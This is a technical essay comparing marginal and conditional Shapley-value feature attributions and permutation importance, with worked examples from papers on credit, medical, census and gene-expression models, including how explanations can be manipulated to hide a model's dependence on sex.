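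But the derivation predicts this agreement. If the original forest is close to p(y | x), its conditional v(S) is close to p(y | x_S), and a good forest trained only on the features in S will also be close to p(y | x_S). The agreement confirms the information reading and suggests that the forests had learned the data well. It is little evidence of how the original forest computes its answers, since nearly all the forests in the comparison are different models with different inputs.

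### Features that seem to reduce accuracy

Frye and colleagues show that marginal removal can give negative global values, even for features that help the model. In the treatment example, they trained a decision tree that matched the probabilities of death exactly, and the global values below follow from those probabilities. The last two columns explain the predicted risk of 0.8 for a severely ill patient who received intensive treatment, compared with the average risk of 0.5.

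| Feature | Global, marginal | Global, conditional | This patient, marginal | This patient, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.217 | 0.140 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Treatment | −0.023 | 0.054 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

Each pair of global values adds up to 0.194, the difference between the model's accuracy of 0.694 and the 0.5 it would have without either feature. Treatment helps slightly, since the best model that uses only severity has an accuracy of 0.692. But the marginal value for treatment is negative, as if knowing the treatment made the model worse. Frye and colleagues are right that the marginal value is misleading as a share of accuracy.

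The negative value comes from giving too much weight to inputs that are possible but uncommon. Some mildly ill patients receive intensive treatment, and some severely ill patients receive light treatment. Marginal removal generates each of these combinations 25 percent of the time, though they make up only 5 percent of the data.

The individual patient's attributions support the other side. Intensive treatment lowers the model's predicted risk by 0.1 at either level of severity. The marginal value of −0.05 has the right sign, but the conditional value is +0.11. The positive value correctly reflects that patients who receive intensive treatment are usually sicker, but a doctor who read it as the effect of treatment in the model would wrongly conclude that intensive treatment raises the predicted risk.

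The abalone network produced a similar result on real data. It used eight features, including four weights and three lengths, and classified 78 percent of the test animals correctly. Marginal removal gave one feature a large negative global value, while the conditional values remained positive. The weights and lengths are so closely correlated that splicing creates animals unlike any in the data, such as one with a large shell and almost no weight.

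However, conditional values aren't guaranteed to be positive for every model. Learning another feature can't lower an optimal model's average accuracy as Frye and colleagues measure it, but a poor model may assign probabilities so badly that an extra feature does lower it. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, avoids this by measuring how well the known features predict the model's own output. Under squared error, more information can't make the best prediction worse, so no feature's importance is negative.

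### Explaining outliers

The clearest result in favor of conditional removal comes from a test where Frye and colleagues knew what made each outlier unusual. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the records, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value. A typical outlier has its first five features near 1 and the other fifteen near 0, or the reverse.

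They trained an isolation forest to find the outliers. This method makes random cuts on individual features and flags records that take few cuts to separate from the rest. The forest classified every record correctly at each noise level they tried. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest attributions.

Marginal explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level (σ = 0.01) and for two-thirds at σ = 0.15. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. In one example, marginal removal gave x₇ more credit than x₂, x₄ or x₅, even though x₇ was perfectly consistent with most of the record.

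Frye and colleagues traced the errors to splicing. Suppose an analyst keeps x₇ = 0 and fills the other features from a normal record. Half of the time, that record's features are all near 1, so the combined record is an outlier even though both original patterns were normal.

To estimate how much of the error comes from the definition itself, we can use a simpler, noiseless detector that outputs 1 if any features disagree and 0 otherwise. Under conditional removal, knowing only some of the fifteen matching features, or only some of the other five, reveals almost nothing. The output jumps to 1 once we know at least one from each group. If we add features in a random order, the first belongs to the fifteen three-quarters of the time, and one of the five then completes the contradiction. The five therefore share about 0.75 of the credit, or 0.15 each, and the fifteen share about 0.25, or less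 than 0.02 each.

Under marginal removal, the first feature we add already conflicts with half of the fills, whichever feature it is. This spreads half of the credit evenly over all twenty features. Each of the five now receives 0.10 and each of the fifteen about 0.03. The five still rank highest, but each receives only about three times as much credit as each of the fifteen, down from nine times.

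So marginal removal can get the ranking right, even in this test. The errors probably also depend on sampling noise and on the isolation forest, which may respond more strongly to some spliced inputs than to others.

Frye and colleagues treat the way they generated the data as the correct explanation, but marginal removal is meant to describe how the forest responds. If the forest responds more strongly to x₇ than to x₂ on spliced records, the marginal explanation describes that response accurately, and the test doesn't show otherwise. The test does show that marginal removal is a poor choice for someone who wants to know what is unusual about a record, which is the main reason to explain an outlier detector.

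Frye and colleagues also explained a network that recognized handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. The conditional attributions clearly picked out the strokes of each digit, while the marginal ones were fainter and more scattered. With marginal removal, the network could make sensible predictions only when nearly all of the original pixels remained, so most of the attribution came from those cases. The conditional attributions are easier to read, but that doesn't make them more accurate. They may look like digits partly because the removed pixels are replaced with values typical of digits.

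### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Supporters of conditional removal have to accept that it breaks the dummy axiom. Gnasso gives the example f = 2x₁ + x₃, where the model doesn't use x₂ but x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Each feature has a variance of 1. The term 2x₁ contributes 4 to the variance of the output, and knowing x₂ explains 0.8² of that, or 2.56. x₂ receives 2.56 if we learn it before x₁ and nothing if we learn it afterward, so its importance is the average, 1.28. The importance of x₁ is 2.72, down from 4 under marginal removal.

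Gnasso considers this a correct answer to a different question from the one marginal removal answers. But Gnasso also describes conditional attributions as showing "model-internal feature use", which can't be right for x₂.

Frye and colleagues see it as an advantage that conditional attributions credit features the model does not use, because this can expose a model that ignores gender but relies on proxies for it. They trained a network to hide its dependence on sex from marginal attributions and found that conditional attributions still credited sex.

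This kind of credit is a warning, but it doesn't prove unfairness. In the moving-company example, conditional removal would give gender credit even if the model used only lifting ability and the company had a good reason to require that ability. An auditor would learn that the predictions were related to gender, but not which input was responsible or whether using it was fair. Datta and colleagues' analysis of the gap between groups is more helpful for finding the input.

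Aas and colleagues' method breaks the axiom, yet they write in an appendix that giving credit to a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". Their own simulations included such a feature. The outcome was the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature had no effect but was equally correlated with all the others. Suppose a model learned this sum exactly, the correlations were 0.5, and every feature in the record equaled 1. The correct conditional attribution would be about 0.71 for the tenth feature and 0.92 for each of the other nine, so by Aas and colleagues' standard, the marginal attribution of zero for the tenth feature would be an error.

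Their formal requirement concerns only v(S), so the result for the tenth feature doesn't violate it. But their plain-language explanation describes influence on the prediction, and most readers would take it to rule this result out.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and says that the conditional approach "assumes causation based on correlation" and that people should avoid it. This criticism is too broad, since one can report that a feature is informative without claiming that it causes anything, and Gnasso explicitly says that conditional attributions do not answer a causal question. The criticism does apply to anyone who presents these attributions as causal effects, and the treatment example shows how easily a reader could make that mistake.

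*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* raises a separate objection, that conditional attributions are highly sensitive to the distribution of the features. In the earlier model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, lowering the correlation between x₂ and x₃ from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the attribution of x₂ from 2.45 to 2.25, although the model and the record stay the same. On the information view, this change is correct, because x₂ now carries less information about x₃. Because of this sensitivity, a bank could get a different explanation for the same customer and the same model after its other customers changed, even if the average of every feature stayed the same.

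## The case for letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional removal is right in general, because people want explanations for different purposes. In their view, marginal removal suits a rejected borrower, who wants to know how the bank's software reached its decision. Conditional removal suits a cancer researcher who trained a model only to learn about the disease and would swap it for another that predicted equally well.

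"True to the Model or True to the Data?" gave the dispute its name. Two of its four authors, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, had created SHAP, and they now treated marginal removal as a separate method with its own uses rather than as an approximation. The four write that being true to the model is best for most applications, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. That puts them closer to Janzing and colleagues than the even-handed title suggests.

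### Lowering a borrower's predicted risk

Chen and colleagues tested the borrower's case on data from LendingClub, a website where people lend money to one another. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default. It adds up weighted features to get the log odds of default, which rise with the predicted probability. They calculated each applicant's attributions both ways and ranked the features by each. Then they set the top ten features in each ranking to their averages, one at a time, starting with the highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

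This result follows arithmetically, because setting a feature of a linear model to its mean lowers the output by exactly the feature's marginal attribution. Following the marginal ranking therefore makes the largest reductions first, and no other ranking can produce a larger total reduction after the same number of steps.

The earlier three-feature example shows how the conditional ranking does worse. The log odds are x₁ + 3x₃, so the model ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x₃. At the point (1, 1, 1), the marginal attributions are (1, 0, 3) and the conditional ones are (1, 1.35, 1.65). Both rankings start with x₃, but the conditional one puts x₂ ahead of x₁, so its second step doesn't change the model's output.

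| Features set to their means | Log odds, marginal order | Log odds, conditional order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| one | 1 | 1 |
| two | 0 | 1 |
| three | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee assumes that features with positive attributions come first. At one point Chen and colleagues describe the marginal order as starting with the largest absolute contribution. That order could begin with a feature that was keeping the risk low, and setting that feature to its mean would raise the risk. With either order, the test scores a ranking by changing one input and leaving the others alone, which is what marginal attributions measure in a linear model. The size of the gap shows how much the two rankings differ on real loans, but it can't show that one is better.

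### What the borrower could do with the answer

Chen and colleagues describe the test as a way for applicants to reduce their risk. But the LendingClub features include age, which applicants can't change to the average. The average is also an arbitrary target for the features they can change. An applicant with exactly average debts gets zero attribution for them, because her distance from the mean is zero, even if paying them off would lower her predicted risk more than any other change she could make.

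Kumar et al. (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an example where acting on an attribution would make the outcome worse. Their model has one feature, x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is f = 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2, the highest possible. The average score is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Seeing a large positive attribution for an above-average x, that person might try to raise x further, but any change would lower the score.

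Marginal and conditional removal agree here because there is only one feature, so a different fill wouldn't help. Kumar and colleagues point instead to methods that search for changes a person could actually make to get a better decision. Marginal attributions are more useful for the borrower's other question of what in her application pushed her score away from the average.

### Searching for genes

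For the researcher's case, Chen and colleagues used measurements of how active 1,000 genes were in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of the genes at random to be causal and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise. Because they simulated the responses, they knew which genes an explanation should include.

They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions and counted how many causal genes appeared by each position in the list. A random ranking would place about four in the top 100. Rankings by marginal and conditional values both beat random ranking, and the conditional ranking included more causal genes than the marginal one throughout the list.

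The likely reason is that some genes rise and fall together. The Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from such a group, and they can be the wrong ones. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.95, only one affects the drug response, and the model uses the other. Marginal removal gives the causal gene no credit. If the measurements are normally distributed, conditional removal gives it on average about 84 percent as much credit as the gene the model uses. A researcher would then probably test both in the laboratory.

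Conditional removal can't tell her which of the two is causal. It also gives credit to harmless genes that are correlated with causal ones. In this experiment the gains outweighed the false leads. That result wasn't guaranteed, because the list of causal genes did not depend on either method. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the loan test, though it covers only one dataset and a very simple simulated response.

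Chen and colleagues then tried a different model, the Elastic Net, which also penalizes the squares of the coefficients and so tends to spread weight across correlated features. Marginal values from the Elastic Net recovered more causal genes than those from the Lasso. The researchers report that this approach worked about as well as using conditional values with the Lasso and took far less computing time.

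A researcher who is free to choose the model may not need conditional removal. The marginal values did badly with the Lasso because they accurately reflected its arbitrary selection among similar genes, and using a model that selects genes less arbitrarily largely fixed the problem. This won't help an auditor, who has to explain a model someone else has already trained.

They also suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, since the two methods agree when features are independent. That would end the disagreement about which values should replace removed features, but a borrower might find it hard to relate a factor that mixes her income, savings and spending to her own finances.

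### Looking for hidden bias

An auditor may need both methods, because a lender's model can depend on gender even if gender is not one of its inputs. In Chen and colleagues' health survey, conditional removal assigned importance to body mass index although the model did not use it. They suggest that the same effect could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers had left out. They add that an analyst could find proxies for such a feature by checking correlations directly.

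However, conditional attributions can miss this kind of dependence. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected feature is x₂ = x₁², which is 1 or 4. The model is f = x₁. People with x₂ = 4 get an extreme score of −2 or 2, while everyone else gets −1 or 1. The average score is zero in both groups, so learning x₂ never changes the expected output, and its conditional attribution is zero for everyone. Marginal removal also gives x₂ an attribution of zero.

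Mougan and colleagues therefore look at the attributions of all the other features together. They train a second model, which they call an inspector, to predict which group a person belongs to from those attributions. They measure its success by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. A higher value means that the features contribute differently for the two groups. The contributions can differ even when both groups receive the same range of scores, for example if income raises one group's scores by as much as address lowers them.

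They compared the two kinds of Shapley value on four prediction tasks from US census data. The two groups were people recorded as White and people recorded as Other. For the income task, the inspector's AUC was 0.736438 with marginal values and 0.736439 with conditional ones. The other three tasks showed equally small differences, which they describe as negligible.

Both the model and the inspector were linear, so each kind of attribution was a linear function of the features, and a linear inspector can usually make the same predictions from either one. The AUCs would then match even if the attributions were very different, so we can't conclude from matching AUCs that the choice of attribution doesn't matter for fairness audits.

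The inspector's coefficients also agreed to about four decimal places, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. If the two sets of attributions had differed much, the same predictions would normally have required different coefficients, so the attributions were probably almost identical. That is surprising for features as closely related as age, marital status and household relationship. A test with nonlinear models would be more informative.

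### The view that both choices fail

Kumar and colleagues considered the same two options and concluded that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. They call the choice a catch-22. Marginal removal relies on the model's output for inputs unlike its training data. If one feature is the product of two others, for instance, almost every replacement value breaks that relationship. Conditional removal requires another model of how the features are related, and its results depend on which features the analyst lists, as in the health survey.

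They prove this last point for a feature that duplicates another. To put numbers on it, suppose a bank approves a loan only if A and B both equal 1, and each is independently 1 half of the time. C is always equal to B. These are the conditional attributions for an approved applicant:

| Feature | Only A and B listed | A, B and C listed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| C | | 0.167 |

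Listing C cuts the credit for B by more than half, and B and C together receive less than B did alone. If B is a sensitive feature, a bank could make it look less important by listing a duplicate. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree in this way. Marginal removal avoids the problem here because the model reads only A and B, so C receives no credit and A and B each stay at 0.375.

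Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in the right context. This answers the catch-22 well when the user has one clear purpose. It doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues' other criticisms, some of which apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree.

Some models multiply their features, as in f = x₁x₂, where both features are independent and average zero. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so each always receives half of the final output. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet raising x₁ by 1 would add only 0.1, while raising x₂ by 1 would add 10. The equal split is a reasonable way to share credit, since neither feature could have produced the result alone, but it doesn't help someone decide which feature to change.

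*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related criticism based on logic. It counts a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule, which is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the record is (1, 0). The only irreducible rule is x₁ = 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. But if the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, x₂ has a Shapley value of −1/8, compared with 3/8 for x₁.

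The paper proves that an irrelevant feature can even rank above a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what the reader expected them to measure. The −1/8 is correct as a statement about averages, because x₂ = 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when x₁ is unknown, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what guaranteed the decision.

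Kumar and colleagues end by calling for methods designed around specific uses, so they too think the purpose should come first. They disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether one of the two Shapley values will then be the right method. Neither is likely to be right for a borrower who wants to know what to change, but conditional values were useful for the gene search.

### What people do with the explanations

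If the purpose should decide, it matters how people use these explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still relied on it when deciding whether a model was ready for use. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight variants of the Shapley value in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to judge whether cases were risky, and collected 3,735 reviews.

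The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud. For each one, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. The layout stayed the same and the variant changed at random. Participants then made a decision and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

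One of the variants fills in each removed feature separately, using that feature's overall distribution. Unlike ordinary marginal removal, this also breaks the dependence among the removed features. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The clarity figures are relative to the average explanation, and the other two columns are relative to no explanation.

| Variant | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
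|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fills | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Participants rated the variant with separate fills the clearest of the eight. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to follow. But ordinary marginal removal is also true to the model, and its clarity rating was slightly below that of conditional removal. Given the standard errors, even the gap between 1.52 and 1.23 could well be due to chance.

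More worryingly, conditional explanations made participants noticeably more confident without making them more accurate. Two other variants, including one that fills every removed feature with its mean, had a similar effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to trust a model too much.

The conditional explanations may also have been computed less accurately than the others. To produce explanations quickly, the study used neural networks trained to imitate each variant. On average, the network for conditional removal identified the correct top feature 63 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for marginal removal and 82 percent for separate fills.

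No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For conditional removal, the 95 percent range is roughly 0.68 to 1.44, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The task also differed from both purposes Chen and colleagues considered. Participants had to decide whether a case was risky, which someone can do well without knowing how the model works or what causes the outcome.

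## Whether behavior on inputs that never occur belongs to the model

In an example from Janzing and colleagues, one input is always a copy of the other, so a model that returns the first input and a model that returns the second agree on every real record. Only marginal removal gives the two models different attributions. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the models differ in a way that an explanation should report.

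### Models that agree on every real record

Both models belong to a family with one adjustable number, c:

$$h_c(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Setting c = 0 gives the model that returns x₁, and c = −1 gives the one that returns x₂. Each input is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match, so the term multiplied by c is zero for every real record. No amount of real data can therefore determine c. Running the model on (1, 0) would be enough to find it, since the output there is 1 + c. At (0, 1), the output is −c.

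Suppose we explain the record (1, 1) by marginal removal. If we know only x₁, half the fills have x₂ = 1 and give 1, and the other half have x₂ = 0 and give 1 + c, so the average output is v = 1 + c/2. If we know only x₂, the outputs are 1 and −c, so v = (1 − c)/2. With neither input known v is 1/2, and with both known it is 1. Adding x₁ therefore raises v by (1 + c)/2 and adding x₂ changes it by −c/2, whichever is added first.

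The conditional attributions don't depend on c, because conditional removal never runs the model on an input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 (returns x₁) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| c = −1 (returns x₂) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| c = −0.5 (averages them) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
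| c = 10 | 11 | −10 | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Each marginal attribution in the table is half of the model's output at an input that never occurs. The real data determine only the sum of the two attributions, which is 0.5 in every row.

The last row requires an extreme model. If the output had to be a probability, c would be limited to values between −1 and 0, and each attribution would stay between 0 and 0.5. Changing c within that range could still move all of the credit from one input to the other.

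The bank's two formulas for savings were equivalent for the same reason. Frye and colleagues count the ways to alter a model's formula without changing its output on real records. When d hidden quantities generate n features, n − d expressions equal zero for every real record. A programmer can add a multiple of any of them to any of the model's n inputs, which gives n(n − d) separate alterations. The h_c family does this by adding c(x₁ − x₂) to the first input of the model that returns x₁. This count may be too low, because the programmer could also multiply each expression by any function of the features before adding it.

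### Training a model to ignore sex

The same algebra can remove a feature from a formula. If a person's other features determine their sex, a programmer can replace sex in the formula with an expression in those features. The new formula gives everyone the same prediction but does not use the sex field, so its marginal attribution for sex is zero. Frye and colleagues object that any gender bias in the original model remains in the new one.

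They tested this on 1994 census records of about 49,000 Americans. A neural network used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right for 85 percent of the people in the test data. Always guessing that the person did not would have been right for about 76 percent. They then trained the network further, running it for each person with the sex entry set to each of its two values and penalizing the difference between the outputs.

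The modified network made the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5 percent of the data and was equally accurate. Its global marginal value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks, and those for sex remained nonzero.

The zero is unsurprising because the penalty targets the same response that marginal removal measures. The small change in the predictions is more striking. The network probably came to rely more on features related to sex, such as marital status or role in the household.

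Still, unlike the h_c models, the two networks are not equivalent on the data. The other census features don't determine sex perfectly, and a disagreement rate of 1.5 percent would mean different predictions for about 700 of the 49,000 people. Those could be the people for whom the sex entry had mattered most. The predicted probabilities could also have changed for many others without crossing the threshold. So the extra training may have removed some real dependence on sex as well as hiding some.

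Marginal explanations can also be manipulated. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* explains that someone can alter a biased model only off the data manifold so that sensitive features receive no attribution.

### Arbitrary differences and hidden ones

Supporters of conditional removal take these examples to show that marginal attributions report arbitrary differences, because c could have any value without affecting anyone whose record the model will process. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* adds that a model could match the true relationship on every real record, with no training or test error, and still have marginal attributions very different from those of the true relationship. Someone who used the model's attributions to learn about the world would then be misled.

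Supporters of marginal removal can reply that conditional attributions hide differences that would matter if the inputs changed. Suppose a hospital stores a test result in two fields. The laboratory types the first, and software copies it into the second. A model trained on these records could be any member of the h_c family. Then an update breaks the copying, and the second field is always zero. For a patient with a positive result, the model now receives (1, 0). Its output is 1 when c = 0, 0 when c = −1, and 11 when c = 10.

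The conditional attributions were (0.25, 0.25) in all three cases, so the hospital could not have used them to foresee the failure. With the marginal attributions, it could have predicted the failure exactly. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 moves it twice as far as changing it to its average of 0.5, so the output changes by −2 times the attribution of x₂. This correctly gives changes of 0, −1 and +10.

The prediction is exact only because h_c is linear. In a neural network, a marginal attribution averages over many spliced records, few of which may resemble the records an actual fault would produce. A hospital worried about broken fields would learn more by simulating the fault directly.

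Janzing and colleagues' causal argument allows for such cases because it separates a patient's true features from the values that reach the program. Their paper opens with image classifiers that fail after changes too small for people to notice. An attacker looking for such a change has no reason to stay on the data manifold. But marginal removal isn't a good way to find these weaknesses either, because it fills features with values from other records instead of searching for the most damaging change.

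The two sides can agree on all the facts about h_c. The data did not determine c, so its value is arbitrary, but the program the hospital installed really does use one particular value. The sides disagree about whether c matters, which depends partly on whether an input such as (1, 0) could ever reach the model.

### Rare, impossible and artificial inputs

An input can be missing from the data because it describes something rare, because it describes something that can't exist, or because it arises only from the procedure that removes features.

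Rare inputs matter to both sides. In Frye and colleagues' treatment example, mildly ill patients who received intensive treatment made up 5 percent of the data. A smaller sample might have contained none of them. But such patients exist and have a true risk of death, which the model will sometimes have to predict. A researcher can check those predictions by collecting more data. Both kinds of removal include these patients, so the two sides disagree about these patients only in how much weight to give them.

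Impossible inputs have no correct output to check a prediction against. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. If an analyst shuffles the pregnancy column to measure its importance, the model makes predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Collecting more data would not show whether the predictions for pregnant men were accurate. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal removal.

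However, a database can contain records that describe no possible person. If a clerk types 6 instead of 60, the model may receive a record of an adult who weighs 6 kg. The model's owner might reasonably want to know what it does with that record, although rejecting the record would be safer than explaining the prediction. The case for including impossible inputs is therefore strongest when people type the data by hand or when sensors can fail independently, and weakest when software checks every record before it reaches the model.

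Artificial inputs come from methods that fill a missing feature with a special value, such as a gray patch over part of a photograph or a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Marginal removal as defined here doesn't produce them, because it always draws real values from the data. The argument about faults also has little force for artificial inputs, since a broken camera rarely puts a gray square over exactly the object an analyst wants to study.

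What a model does with an artificial input depends on whether its training included such inputs. To estimate conditional values, Frye and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the original model's output from only some of the features. They marked each missing feature with −1, a value that never appears in their data, and the network learned during training to treat it as missing information. The original model had no such training, so it would treat −1 as an unusually low number.

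### What determines the output where there is no data

Where there are no training data, a model's output depends on the learning method. Hooker and Mentch showed this with *permutation importance*, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling the column is the same as removing that feature marginally and keeping the others.

One simulation used ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had weights of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. A linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network were each trained on 2,000 records at a time. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in order of their weights for every kind of model.

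Hooker and Mentch then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9 without changing the weights. The linear model's ranking stayed the same. For the forest and the neural network, x₁ and x₂ moved above the equally weighted x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

The linear result follows from a formula that does not involve correlations between features. For a linear model fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, a feature's expected permutation importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance. Shuffling creates the same unusual records for every model, but they cause problems only when the model is flexible enough to behave differently on them.

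In a second test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. With small samples, any correlation between x₁ and x₂ pushed them above those three. Larger samples removed the effect when the correlation was weak, but even 5,000 records only reduced it when the correlation was strong. This makes sense if the missing inputs are rare, because a larger sample will contain some of them, whereas more data would not help if they were impossible.

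A simpler simulation shows what happens inside a forest. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so almost all the training records lie near the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Shuffling x₂ creates records in the empty corners, such as (0.9, 0.1), where the outcome should be about 0.9.

A decision tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. Every rectangle contains some training records, so one that covers an empty corner must also cover part of a region with data. In some trees, it extends to records where both features are high, and the tree predicts a value near 0.9. In others, it extends to records where both are low, and the prediction is closer to 0.1. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction for (0.9, 0.1) falls between these values. Changing x₂ has therefore lowered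 the output even though x₂ doesn't affect the outcome.

Hooker and Mentch compared 100 neural networks trained on this task and found that their outputs varied much more away from the data than near it. A new random seed could therefore change a marginal attribution or a deletion score while leaving most predictions on real data nearly the same. The forest's errors in the corners were more systematic because they came from the way trees divide up the space.

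Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation importance is misleading, but they judge it by the weights that generated the outcome. The forest uses x₂ even though it is irrelevant to the outcome, because x₂ is so similar to x₁ that many trees split on it and still predict well. An auditor who wants to know which columns the forest uses should therefore see a positive importance for x₂, but a scientist who wants to know what drives the outcome should not rely on that number.

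The alternatives that Hooker and Mentch recommend don't recover the weights either. One redraws a feature from its conditional distribution, and others train a new model after dropping or shuffling the feature. In their simulations, all of these methods understated the importance of x₁ and x₂ relative to their weights when the two were correlated, because each could partly stand in for the other. Shuffling without retraining had exaggerated their importance. For a linear model with two normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9, conditional redrawing reduces each feature's importance by 81 percent. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that their alternatives understate correlated features and suggest also removing such features in pairs.

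They found a similar disagreement in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its column and kept the same forest, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new one. The new forest could probably get much of the same information from other features, such as the season. The result from retraining is useful for deciding which measurements to stop collecting, but someone worried that the thermometer might fail next week would want the result from the original forest, because that forest still uses the temperature column.

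### How much an attribution reveals about the function

If marginal attributions describe the function, they should help us identify the function a model computes. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea mathematically for the marginal version of SHAP. The paper assumes that we know the model's type of function, such as a decision tree of limited depth, and its prediction for one record. We can then use an explanation of that prediction to rule out every function that would have received different attributions.

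Ruling out a few functions may tell us very little, so Günther and colleagues set a higher standard. They call an explanation *informative* if the functions that remain are less flexible as a group than the functions that were possible before. They measure flexibility by the *Rademacher complexity* of a set of functions F:

$$R_n(F) = E\left[\,\sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, f(x_i)\right]$$

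Here the xᵢ are n records drawn from the data, and each σᵢ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip. For each set of labels, we pick the function in F that matches them best. The complexity is high if F contains a good match for almost any pattern of labels.

Günther and colleagues first consider full support, where data can fall anywhere in the input space. They divide the space into a grid and allow any function that is constant within each cell and takes values between −1 and 1. Given enough records, marginal attributions are informative here because their sum and the prediction together determine the model's average output. Suppose a square has four equally likely cells. If the prediction in one cell is 0 and the attributions sum to 0, the average output must be 0. This rules out a function that equals 1 in the other three cells, since its average is 0.75. The remaining functions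 can no longer match every pattern of labels.

They then put all the data on the diagonal of the square, where x₁ = x₂, and assume we already know the average output. Marginal attributions are now uninformative, however many records we use to measure complexity. We can give any function that makes the right prediction the required attributions by changing its values in the cells away from the diagonal. This changes none of its outputs on real data, so the explanation gives us no new information about them.

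In the h_c family, the marginal attribution of x₂ is −c/2, so one explanation is enough to determine c and identify the function completely. Under this definition the explanation is still uninformative, because Günther and colleagues measure flexibility only on records drawn from the data, where all the h_c models have the same outputs and therefore the same ability to match labels. Their diagonal result shows that marginal attributions may contain no information about a model's behavior on real records. We can conclude that they contain no information about the model only if we have already decided that its other behavior is irrelevant.

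On the diagonal, either feature reveals the other, so conditional attributions give each feature half of the difference between the prediction and the average output. We already know both numbers, so we could compute these attributions without the explanation. They therefore rule out none of the remaining functions, whereas marginal attributions rule out some.

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal attributions are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when data can occur anywhere in the input space. Apart from the average output, the marginal attributions for a record depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with it. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn record almost never shares an exact value with the explained record. A deep enough tree can therefore give the outputs needed for particular attributions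 on the inputs that affect them and still match any labels on the other records.

For trees with a fixed maximum depth, the attributions become informative once enough records are used to measure complexity, because a shallow tree has too few rectangles to adjust its outputs in one place without affecting many others.

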